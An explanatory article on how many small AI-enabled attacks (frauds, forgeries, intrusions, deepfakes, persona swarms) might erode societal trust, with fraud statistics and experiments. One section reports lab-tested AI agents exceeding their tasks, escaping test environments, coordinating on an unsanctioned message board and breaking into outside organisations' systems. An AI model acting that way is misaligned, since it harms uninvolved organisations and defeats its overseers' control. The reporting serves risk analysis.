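# Erosion of societal trust as a path to catastrophe: many small AI-enabled attacks and distrust between citizens and governments

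## What the argument says

The erosion of societal trust is one of the slower ways artificial intelligence (AI) might contribute to a catastrophe. Researchers who take this possibility seriously expect criminals, hostile states and others to use AI for frauds, intrusions and forgeries. A society could survive any one of these attacks, but over the years they would wear down people's confidence in their institutions and in each other, until the society could no longer govern itself or withstand a shock. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk deals instead with sudden events, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that seizes control.

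An invented example shows how such attacks might combine in a country of ten million people over a single year. In February, criminals copy young people's voices from online videos and use them to phone the grandparents, crying and asking for bail money. Four thousand families pay. In May, an intruder uses an AI system to do most of the technical work of locking a regional hospital's registration system. The staff work on paper for nine days and postpone six hundred operations. In September, two hundred thousand households receive fake notices in the tax office's format that announce a new bank account for payments. The tax office sends a correction in the same format, and many people throw both away. Three weeks before the November election, a video appears that seems to show the interior minister taking cash from a contractor. She calls it a fake, one laboratory agrees with her, another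 does not, and people vote without knowing whether it is real.

None of this would bring a country down. The banks refund part of the money, the hospital recovers, and the tax office collects nearly as much as the year before. But some pensioners stop answering calls from unknown numbers, including calls from the hospital. Parliament requires people to identify themselves before they post online, and supporters of the losing party see the law as an attempt to silence them. The following winter a river rises, and the emergency service texts eighty thousand people to leave their homes within six hours. The argument depends on how many of them believe the text.

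The ingredients, at least, are ordinary. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that criminals already use AI for cybercrime and impersonation scams. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a hospital registration desk that goes back to paper among the ways in which digital trust erodes, next to leaked data and fabricated records, and adds that what most organisations call cybersecurity deals only with the leaks. Events of this size are low-intensity attacks: hostile acts that use AI, harm some people or services, and are too small to threaten a society by themselves. (The video counts only if it really is a fake, which is part of the trouble.)

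### The five links

Laid out as a causal chain, the argument has five links:

1. AI makes low-intensity attacks cheap, so they become frequent.
2. The attacks lower people's trust in institutions and in one another.
3. Governments respond with controls and secrecy, the public distrusts them more for it, and each reaction feeds the other.
4. People who trust neither their institutions nor each other stop acting together on problems that need joint action.
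5. The weakened society collapses, or fails under a shock that it would otherwise have survived.

The argument is that AI makes attacks easier mostly by reducing the skill and labour they require. According to *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) lowers the skill needed for a convincing personal attack. It also lets attackers revise their material faster and tailor it to one victim's relationships and fears. None of this requires AI far more advanced than today's. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five possible futures. In one of them, "Open Frontier", AI progress slows down and security measures still struggle to contain many of the harms. Attacks that are easier to produce are not necessarily effective, however. In *AI in State-Directed Influence*, Busuioc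 (2026) points out that a propagandist with an AI system still has to get past the platforms' algorithms and a sceptical audience. She nonetheless regards the slow build-up of low-level distortion, and the resulting loss of institutional trust, as a more consequential threat than any one campaign.

Attacks may lower trust, but they could also raise it. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* warned in 2023 that the spread of synthetic media could erode public trust in the institutions of government, but this was a forecast, not a measurement. A family that loses its savings may blame the thief and trust its bank more for refunding the money.

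*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes fairly precisely how distrust between governments and citizens can spiral. Officials under pressure to look efficient and legitimate tend to treat criticism as a challenge to their authority, so they band together against it. Citizens who get no answer give up or turn to scattered resistance, and the two sides lose the channel through which they might have settled the matter. The paper is discussing automated welfare decisions, so applying this mechanism to a government under attack is an analogy.

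Such a spiral need not keep growing. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models mathematically how people adjust their trust in AI-run administration according to their own predisposition, the views of those around them and the controversies they hear about. Their level of trust in turn affects how strongly the next controversy flares up. In the model, the same shock fades below a threshold and grows above it, depending on how trust and controversy are coupled.

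As a simplified example, suppose a scandal lowers public trust in a government by 10 points, and each round of reaction causes a further loss *r* times as large as the last. The total loss is 10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the total levels off at 20 points. If *r* is 1.1, the successive losses are 10, 11, 12.1 points and so on, and they keep growing until something outside the cycle stops them. Calming one scandal does little for a country where *r* is above 1. It has to lower *r*, perhaps through courts that can overturn a bad law or ministries that publish what they know.

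For the argument to hold, low trust must then undermine cooperation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people stop trying to find out what is true because checking has become too hard. In the flooded town, such people wait to see what their neighbours do. But people also cooperate out of habit, for pay, from fear of a fine, or because they can see the water, and none of these motives depends much on trust in the ministry.

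The last step in the argument, from distrust to collapse, has the least direct evidence. Researchers can count frauds and survey people about trust, but support for this step comes mainly from theory and historical analogy. A government that most of its citizens distrust may keep collecting taxes and repairing power lines for decades.

Each link can fail separately, which lowers the confidence that the whole argument deserves. Someone who gives each of the five links a 70 per cent chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones held, should give the full chain about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 to the fifth power). The 70 per cent is arbitrary, but it shows how quickly moderate doubts add up. The calculation is also too crude in one respect, because the links are matters of degree. Trust can fall a little, and cooperation can suffer in some towns and not in others. Trust can also fall for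 reasons unrelated to AI, so the second half of the chain might happen without the first, and AI would not be a cause.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The argument concerns two kinds of trust. Institutional trust is people's expectation that government, courts, media and similar bodies will act competently and fairly. Interpersonal trust is their expectation that most other people, including strangers, will deal honestly with them. A forged tax notice weakens institutional trust, while a scam using a cloned voice mainly weakens interpersonal trust. A person can lose one kind and keep the other. For example, neighbours who expect no help from the government may still help each other during a flood.

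Trustworthiness differs from trust in that it depends on whether a person or institution deserves trust, whatever people think. A fall in trust is no loss if the institution did not deserve that trust. For example, campaigners distrusted SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined citizens' data to flag possible welfare fraud, and organised against it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* recounts that they brought questions of right and wrong back into public debate. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI. The Dutch public would have been worse off if they had trusted the system more. Likewise, if the invented hospital's managers turn out to have neglected the backups for years, patients who then think less of them are judging them more accurately.

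Attacks can make caution reasonable even where an institution has done nothing wrong. Suppose one in a thousand messages in the tax office's name used to be forged, and a wave of attacks raises the share to one in five. A citizen is right to become warier of such messages, but he is harmed because he now also ignores the four in five that are genuine. A simple way to tell genuine messages from forgeries, such as a number he can call or an account he can log into, would undo most of this harm without anyone having to persuade him to be more trusting. For the same reason, researchers who find lower trust in hospitals or courts in a survey also need to examine how those institutions behaved before concluding that the decline is harmful.

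### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew attention to slow disasters in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and he sorted such risks into four classes. A "bang" is a relatively sudden extinction. In a "crunch", humanity survives, but something permanently prevents it from developing into a far more advanced "posthuman" civilisation. In a "shriek", such a civilisation arises but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", it arises but gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

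Bostrom's whimpers are slow, but the erosion of trust is not one of them, because whimpers happen to a posthuman civilisation, through evolutionary pressure or at the hands of aliens. A modern society that broke down and never recovered would be a crunch, but his causes of crunches, among them exhausted resources and a world government that halts progress, do not include distrust either. He also thought a crunch much less probable than a bang. He contributed the general point that sudden extinction is not the only existential disaster. In *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, he explained that he had chosen the labels to draw attention to "subtler ways" of meeting disaster.

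Bostrom's definition is strict, mainly because of the word "permanently". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be "endurable" in his terms, because humanity could eventually recover from it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical chapter on his essay, argues that the definition is unnecessarily strict because it treats suffering on a planetary scale as a lesser class of problem. The wider notion of catastrophic risk covers such cases. It is the risk of harm on a civilisational scale, such as a million deaths or the collapse of government across a large region, whether or not humanity recovers.

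Researchers define catastrophe differently. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or, as MIT Sloan reports, more than $100 billion in losses. A long series of frauds could in principle cause losses that large without any government collapsing, so reaching the financial threshold is by itself weak evidence of collapse.

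Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) described the damage to public information in more detail in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They expected AI systems to tailor disinformation to each reader, at a scale human propagandists could not match, and to exploit people's attachment to chatbots. Some readers would believe the lies and others would come to distrust mainstream accounts altogether, and Hendrycks and colleagues counted both as damage. People who never know whom to trust might withdraw into ideological enclaves and treat anything from outside as a possible deception, which would make it hard for society to solve problems that need everyone's cooperation. This account outlines most of the argument's chain. Hendrycks and colleagues also described part of the spiral between governments and citizens. They feared that governments would overreact to misuse with intense surveillance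 and, in the worst case, lasting totalitarian rule. These passages are reasoned forecasts and do not estimate how much disinformation it would take to cause this damage.

A year later, Kasirzadeh (2024) stated the hypothesis explicitly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which distinguishes two pathways to catastrophe. A decisive pathway leads there through one abrupt, overwhelming event, which is how the philosopher Toby Ord understands existential catastrophe. In an accumulative pathway, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb a shock and recover its functions, until a trigger causes collapse. Erosion of trust is one of several factors in her model, alongside economic upheaval and surveillance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow pathway that requires no attackers, in which people lose influence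 because economies and states no longer depend on their work.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Writers on the subject often shift between two claims without distinguishing them. The strong claim is that the erosion of trust causes the catastrophe, because it leads a society to collapse after a disturbance that a healthier one would have absorbed. The weak claim is that the erosion makes other catastrophes more likely or more severe. Low trust is then a risk factor for catastrophe, as high blood pressure is for strokes.

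Hendrycks and colleagues mostly defend the weak claim. They argue that manipulation undermines democracy, which makes a permanent dictatorship more likely, and that cyberattacks make war more likely. They add that a public without a shared picture of reality would find it harder even to discuss the dangers of AI. Kasirzadeh defends something close to the strong claim, though she treats the erosion of trust as one cause among several. She also allows for a milder reading of her hypothesis, in which the outcome is catastrophic but not existential. The causal claim stays the same in that reading, so someone could accept the strong claim about the collapse of one country's government but reject it about humanity as a whole.

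The two claims are easier to tell apart by the size of the trigger than by their wording. Suppose the flood in the invented country would have killed forty people in an ordinary year, but instead sets off a breakdown of public order from which the state never recovers. In that case, lost trust caused the catastrophe. If the trigger is a pandemic that would have killed two million people anyway, and it kills three and a half million because many people ignore the health ministry, then lost trust made a catastrophe worse. The harm described by the weak claim can still be large, since the 1.5 million extra deaths in the pandemic example would pass the million mark on their own.

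Researchers can gather evidence on the weak claim by comparing how trusting and distrustful societies came through the same epidemic or financial crisis. For the strong claim, they would need cases in which a modern state fell mainly because its people had stopped believing it, and they would have to separate the effects of distrust from those of the poverty, war or misrule that usually came with it.

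## Low-intensity attacks that use AI, and how common they are

The first link in the chain is the claim that AI makes small attacks cheap and therefore frequent. It is the easiest of the five links to check, because victims file complaints, firms report break-ins and police forces publish totals. The attacks differ mainly in what they harm: people's money and identity, services and data, public debate, or the officials who run institutions.

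Fraud costs its victims the most money. In 2025, criminals used social media and messaging apps to recruit American savers into fake "investment clubs", and promoted some of the clubs with AI-generated videos of celebrities or chief executives. People filed about 1,600 complaints about the clubs and reported $160 million in losses, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

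Attacks on services and data include break-ins, theft of records and extortion. In October 2026 India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, described a campaign in which criminals used publicly available AI tools to break into Indian organisations for money. The time from first entry to final damage fell from days to a few hours, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems*. Organisations that fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered a second, larger attack within days.

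Attackers use forged media and false personas to target public debate. In the last days of Ireland's October 2025 presidential campaign, a forged news bulletin on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Connolly was still running and went on to win the election.

Some attackers target individual officials. In January 2026 users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures from ordinary photographs of women, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. Others impersonate officials. In May 2025 the FBI warned of a messaging campaign in which people, some of them using AI-generated voices, posed as senior US officials.

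### When an attempt pays

A fraudster has reason to make an attempt when its expected gain exceeds its cost. If *p* is the chance of success, *v* the gain from a success and *c* the cost of one attempt, the attempt pays when

*p* × *v* > *c*

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $2,000 and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so an attempt brings in $2 on average. If a person has to research the target and write the message, and this costs $5, the fraudster loses $3 per attempt on average. If software does the same work for five cents, he makes $1.95. Even if the software's messages were much less convincing and only one in ten thousand succeeded, an attempt would bring in 20 cents on average, four times its cost.

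These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how cheaper fraud can affect trust. If each attempt costs $5, the fraudster has to fool at least one target in 400 to break even. At five cents, one in 40,000 is enough. When attempts are cheaper, more people therefore see an attack for each person who loses money. Nearly all of the 40,000 delete the message and lose nothing, but they have learned that such messages may be false.

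AI can also raise *p*. According to the FBI, investment scammers use it to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim. But many scammers already had cheap labour. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. Such a group probably gains less from AI than a lone fraudster who could never have hired anyone.

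Besides writing the message, a fraudster has to pay for phone numbers, accounts or advertising space, and get the message past filters. Suppose $4 of the original $5 went on writing and $1 on delivery. Software that writes the message for one cent cuts the total to $1.01. An attempt is then profitable if one in a thousand succeeds but not if one in ten thousand does, so fraudsters still have no financial reason to send poor messages in bulk. A phone company or platform can therefore hold back attacks by making delivery more expensive, without detecting whether AI wrote the messages.

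Criminals also have to turn a successful attack into money they can spend. The *v* in the formula is the amount they keep, which is less than the victim loses if a bank recalls the transfer or a middleman takes a share. Some criminals still send couriers to collect cash or gold in person. The FBI received about 725 complaints about such couriers in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. AI does little to make couriers cheaper, but cryptocurrency removes much of the difficulty of collecting the money. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million of the $893 million in losses that people linked to AI.

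Better defence lowers *p*. The FBI credits Operation Level Up, its programme against cryptocurrency investment scams, with preventing more than $500 million in potential losses since 2024. People also become harder to fool as attacks multiply, which lowers *p* further, but they then ignore some genuine messages too.

The formula fits attackers less well when they want something other than money. A government that pays for propaganda cannot measure its gain in money. Someone who makes a sexual fake of a politician needs no courier or bank account, and the image does harm as soon as other people see it. Such harassment has fewer of the practical limits that hold back fraud, so cheaper tools may matter more there.

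### AI personas that work together

Propaganda, like fraud, used to be limited by the human labour it required. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, paid people to run fake accounts on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate how cost and slow revision limit what human staff can do. The paper adds that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so finding no effect on votes does not prove that it failed.

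In an older botnet, many accounts repeat the same material on a fixed schedule until a platform's algorithm treats it as popular. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They pursue shared aims but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt to people's reactions in real time.
- They need little human supervision.
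- They can work across several platforms.

A botnet spreading an invented rumour that a local hospital is hiding deaths would post the same sentence from five hundred accounts within an hour. In a swarm, one persona might spend months chatting about school lunches in a parents' group before mentioning a neighbour's bad experience at the hospital. Another, in a football forum, might dispute the rumour at first and later appear to be convinced.

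Platforms usually catch botnets by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so varied personas would be harder to detect. They could also mislead readers. Independent agreement among forty strangers is some evidence for a rumour, so a reader who doesn't realise that one operator runs all forty personas will give the rumour more weight than the operator's word deserves.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that language models have shifted deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments and that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of web domains. Few people visit these sites. They appear to be meant mainly for the software that collects training text for language models, so that later chatbots may repeat the network's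 claims.

None of these cases, as described, has all five features of a swarm. The more alarming possibilities are predictions: one operator with thousands of personas, a false consensus that seems to span political camps, and millions of small experiments to find the wording that works. In the extreme case, personas would cast so much doubt on courts and electoral commissions that people accept a postponed election. Schroeder and colleagues present these claims as conditional and name forces that could weaken the effects. Users are growing more sceptical of unverified content, some are moving to smaller communities, and platforms lose business if too many people leave. But platforms have only a limited incentive to act, because fake accounts also inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising.

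### What the counts show

The most detailed figures are American. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than the year before. Its report for that year was the first to give separate figures for AI (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). People mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints, or 2.2 per cent of the total. Those complaints accounted for $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of losses. The table compares AI-related losses with total losses for some of the main crime types. In "business email compromise", a criminal poses as, say, an executive or supplier to redirect a payment.

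| Crime type, 2025 | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
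| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. Voice-cloning calls to grandparents are a common subject of warnings but account for far less, just over $5 million. People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of the AI-related complaints but bore 39 per cent of the losses.

Ransomware is software that blocks a computer system until the victim pays. The FBI acknowledges that the loss figure in the ransomware row is artificially low. The figure usually leaves out lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims report no amount at all. It also would not include the six hundred postponed operations at the invented hospital.

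The AI column could be too low or too high. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a good fake goes unnoticed. The FBI says the gap in investment fraud between $632 million and more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The gap alone cannot show this, because it would be the same if most of the scams used no AI. The column may also overcount somewhat, because the label covers complaints "reporting AI-related information", which could include a scam that sold a non-existent AI trading system and used no AI at all.

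Many victims never complain to anyone. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, more than seven times the FBI's total. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the federation puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation seems to have scaled up both FBI numbers by the same factor. If so, its estimate provides no independent evidence about the share of losses that involves AI.

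The losses in the FBI report grew faster, in percentage terms, before convincing chatbots reached the public at the end of 2022 than they did afterwards. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, then took three more years to double. The number of complaints rose by only 27 per cent between 2020 and 2025 while losses grew fivefold, so the average loss per complaint went from about $5,300 to $20,700.

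Reported frauds have become much more expensive but only somewhat more numerous, which counts against the claim that AI makes attacks frequent but does not refute it. People rarely report a message they deleted, so IC3's figures would hardly reflect a large rise in failed attempts. AI could also be sustaining growth that would otherwise have slowed.

Surveys reach people who never file a complaint. The World Economic Forum's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents had suffered from cyber-enabled fraud in 2025 or knew someone who had. Infosecurity Magazine's *World Economic Forum* adds that 77 per cent of respondents to the same survey reported an increase in such fraud. The respondents were 804 business leaders in 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers, whose job includes detecting attacks.

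The 73 per cent also includes respondents who only knew a victim. If each respondent would hear about fraud against any of a hundred other people, and fraud struck at random, a victim rate of only 1.3 per cent would produce that figure. The survey is therefore better evidence of how many people hear about fraud than of how many suffer it, though the number who hear about it may be more useful for a study of trust.

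The World Economic Forum also found that 87 per cent of respondents saw AI-related vulnerabilities increase. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit, so this figure doesn't count attacks either. Over the same period, the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37 to 64 per cent.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses news reports to count AI incidents. Its count can rise because incidents become more common or because journalists write about them more. The news seldom covers the defrauding of a single pensioner, so the monitor captures large or strange events better than frequent small attacks.

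### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI laboratories themselves became a source of attacks. They test and train AI agents, which are systems that carry out long series of actions on their own, and some of these tests measure how well an agent can hack. Several times that year, agents went beyond their assigned tasks and entered outside organisations' computers.

The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, but the activity leading up to it dated back to May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026) reports that as many as 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together through an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had missed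 or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also entered other companies' systems.

The lasting damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Politicians still reacted quickly. On 23 July two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" and cited the break-in as an example of the danger.

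In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three companies' systems during tests. By October, it had disclosed at least four instances that year of its models hacking outside systems, according to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026). In September, OpenAI apologised to Australia after its agents entered government websites, including a Medicare statistics portal. On 15 October, CERT-In announced that agents from several AI developers had read personal data and confidential business records at Indian organisations.

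iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* compares these incidents. The agents in India seem to have used access that someone had left open, whereas those at Hugging Face also exploited flaws in its software. But the Indian cases involved personal data and more than one developer, which makes them worse in those respects.

Neither the Indian organisations nor the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure noticed the intrusions. They found out because the laboratories reviewed their own records and told them, which criminals would not do. An organisation that can overlook a laboratory's agent reading its files can presumably overlook a criminal's, so any count that relies on reports from victims will miss some of the quieter break-ins. Governments can miss them too, because, as iAfrica observes, they depend on the companies whose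 agents cause the breaches to disclose them voluntarily.

These intrusions count as low-intensity attacks because of their effects, although no person had a hostile purpose. The formula for when an attempt is profitable does not apply to them, because nobody at the laboratory stood to gain from the break-in. Recalling payments or arresting couriers would not prevent the next one. CERT-In advises laboratories to cut their tests off from the open internet except where a task strictly needs it. It recommends enforcing this limit through the network, since an agent might not follow an instruction to stay within it.

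The agency gives everyone else more ordinary advice. The agents and the criminals in India both got in through conventional lapses, such as exposed passwords and outdated software, so organisations that fix these would be safer from both. Mint reports, though, that AI agents found and exploited the lapses faster and more thoroughly than human attackers.

### Whether small operations add up

Before generative AI arrived, scholars of cyber conflict were already debating whether a state can gain anything important from operations that are each too minor to start a war. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that it can. Because networks are connected and new weaknesses keep appearing, they argue, rival states are always able to exploit one another. A state that keeps doing so can shift the balance of power without having to force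 anyone to give in, while one that only threatens to retaliate, as in nuclear deterrence, leaves the initiative to its rivals. Years of stealing industrial designs or emptying cryptocurrency exchanges can build up an industry, or pay for a weapons programme in spite of sanctions, even though each theft changes little.

Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that most cyber operations are too slow, too weak or too volatile to bring a strategic gain. He treats them as a form of subversion, in which an attacker secretly turns someone else's system against its owner. The attacker has to stay hidden inside a system that he did not design and does not fully understand. As a result, improving the speed of an operation, the intensity of its effects or the attacker's control over them usually worsens the other two. Working fast leaves less time to study the system, which makes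 failure and discovery more likely. Larger effects are harder to prepare in secret and more likely to spread in unintended ways.

His main evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. The hackers who cut off electricity to parts of the country in December 2015 had prepared for many months, but the power was back within hours. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, did billions of dollars of damage, but it spread far beyond Ukraine and even hit companies in Russia.

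AI could loosen this trade-off, mainly by making attacks faster. CERT-In found that attacks now take hours instead of days, although the victims had left easy openings, and a power grid may be much harder to attack. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that control remains a problem. Hundreds of agents worked together quickly, but they attacked a company that OpenAI did not want to attack. This was an accident during testing, so it is weak evidence about military hackers, but it is the kind of failure one would expect from Maschmeyer's argument.

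Both theories are about the attacker's gains, but the erosion of trust depends on the harm to the target. An operation can do harm without achieving its sponsor's goals, as NotPetya did. Attackers who want only money or confusion also need less control than a state with a precise aim, so Maschmeyer's trade-off constrains them less.

Persistence theory supports the trust argument less than it may seem to. Thefts add up because the thief keeps what he took, but a hospital that restores its computers or a bank that refunds a customer repairs some of the damage before the next attack. Many small attacks will gradually weaken a society only if people lose confidence faster than they regain it.

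## How fake content makes people doubt true content

Forged media can lower trust in three ways, and the video of the interior minister in the invented election shows all of them. Some voters believed it. Others could not decide whether it was real. A few concluded that no video proves anything, and they will dismiss the next one even if it shows a real bribe. Public warnings about deepfakes, recordings that AI has made or altered to show something that never happened, mostly concern people who believe the fake.

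The argument about trust requires only that fake content makes people uncertain and leads them to reject true content. Forgers often fail to make people believe a particular lie, but even failed attempts can spread doubt, as with scam messages that people recognise and delete. In the invented flood, false text messages do harm if they make some of the eighty thousand residents hesitate over a true one, even if nobody believes the false ones. Belief in falsehoods can lower trust as well, since a voter who wrongly thinks the minister took a bribe will think less of the government, but the argument would hold even if such deceptions turned out to be rare. According to the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, some scholars fear a general loss of trust in new information more than they fear belief in falsehoods.

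### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose a share *f* of the items that reach a reader is fake. She catches a share *d* of the fakes and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the genuine items. The chance that an item she accepts is genuine is then

(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*) / [(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*) + *f*(1 − *d*)]

The table gives figures per 1,000 items seen by a reader who catches 60 per cent of fakes and rejects 10 per cent of genuine items. The top line is the number of genuine items she accepts, and the bottom line is that number plus the fakes she accepts.

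| Share of fakes | Genuine items accepted | Fakes accepted | Accepted items that are genuine | Rejected items that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 4 | 99.6% | 94% |
| 10% | 810 | 40 | 95% | 60% |
| 30% | 630 | 120 | 84% | 28% |
| 50% | 450 | 200 | 69% | 14% |

The reader is equally skilled in every row, so what she accepts becomes less reliable only because more fakes circulate. This gives her reason to trust her own judgement less. The last column shows that where fakes are rare, nearly everything a suspicious reader rejects is genuine.

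She can respond by becoming warier. Suppose she now catches 90 per cent of fakes but rejects 40 per cent of genuine items. If 30 per cent of items are fake, the share of accepted items that are genuine rises from 84 to 93 per cent, but she discards 280 genuine items per thousand received instead of 70. If only 1 per cent are fake, the same wariness raises that share by about 0.3 percentage points, and she discards nearly 300 more genuine items per thousand. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the items are, since ignoring a genuine tax notice leads to a reminder but ignoring a genuine evacuation order may be fatal.

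Nobody knows what share of content is fake (*f*), so people rely on guesses, which news reports and official warnings influence. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Warnings can increase doubt even when the number of attacks does not rise. If they convince a reader that 30 per cent of what she sees is fake when the real share is 1 per cent, she will doubt a lot of true content and avoid very little fake content.

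During the 2024 US election, people accused Kamala Harris of faking photographs of a crowd, according to the Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own pictures. One viral post claimed the photographs were fake because the side of Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. The public had heard for months that AI fakes would flood the election, and some people applied that warning to a real photograph.

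### Experiments on uncertainty and trust

In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, the political scientists Vaccari and Chadwick describe a spiral in which fabricated content makes people uncertain, then distrustful, then cynical, and cynical people take less care over what they share. They had tested the early steps in a 2020 experiment with 2,005 British adults. Each participant watched one of three versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Two short versions, of 4 and 26 seconds, ended with the fake Obama crudely insulting Donald Trump. The full version went on to reveal that the comedian Jordan Peele was speaking the words. Participants then said whether Obama had ever used that insult about Trump.

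The short clips left more viewers uncertain than the full video did, but deceived no more of them, as the argument about trust would predict. About 15 and 16 per cent of those who saw the two clips answered yes, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw the full video, which included the reveal. But 35 and 37 per cent of the clips' viewers answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5 per cent for the full video.

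The result for trust itself is much weaker. Participants who were unsure about the video rated their trust in news on social media 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale. The short clips raised the share of people who were unsure by about 8.5 percentage points, so they lowered average trust through uncertainty by only 0.015 points. Vaccari and Chadwick could assign the videos at random but not the uncertainty, and some other trait may make people both unsure and distrustful. Every participant saw some version of the deepfake, and the reveal may have made people more certain than they would otherwise have been. In that case, the clips did less harm than the comparison suggests.

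Later experiments measured trust more directly. Simon and Altay describe a small German study by Weikmann and colleagues (2024), in which people who had seen a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that the video was fake. Participants saw one short video and the researchers did not follow up, so the drop may have lasted only minutes.

In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (2024), Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian asked 2,735 Americans to judge headlines and varied the share of false ones from 17 to 83 per cent. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards and became overconfident in their ability to tell true from false, but they did not rate individual headlines as less accurate. The experiment used ordinary false news, with no AI involved, but it shows that people can lose trust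 in the news as a whole while still believing much the same stories.

People who trust the news less may even read more of it. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those readers' trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche* itself, fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers normally differ). Yet they visited its website about 2.5 per cent more often in the following days, and five months later slightly more of them still subscribed. A plausible explanation is that a careful source becomes more valuable when the alternatives become less reliable. If people in the flooded town behaved like these subscribers, they would trust text messages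 less and check the emergency service's website more. But the subscribers were already paying for a newspaper, and people who follow no news have no such source to turn to.

### The liar's dividend

When people know that fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". A liar can gain it without anyone forging anything, as long as the public considers forgery plausible.

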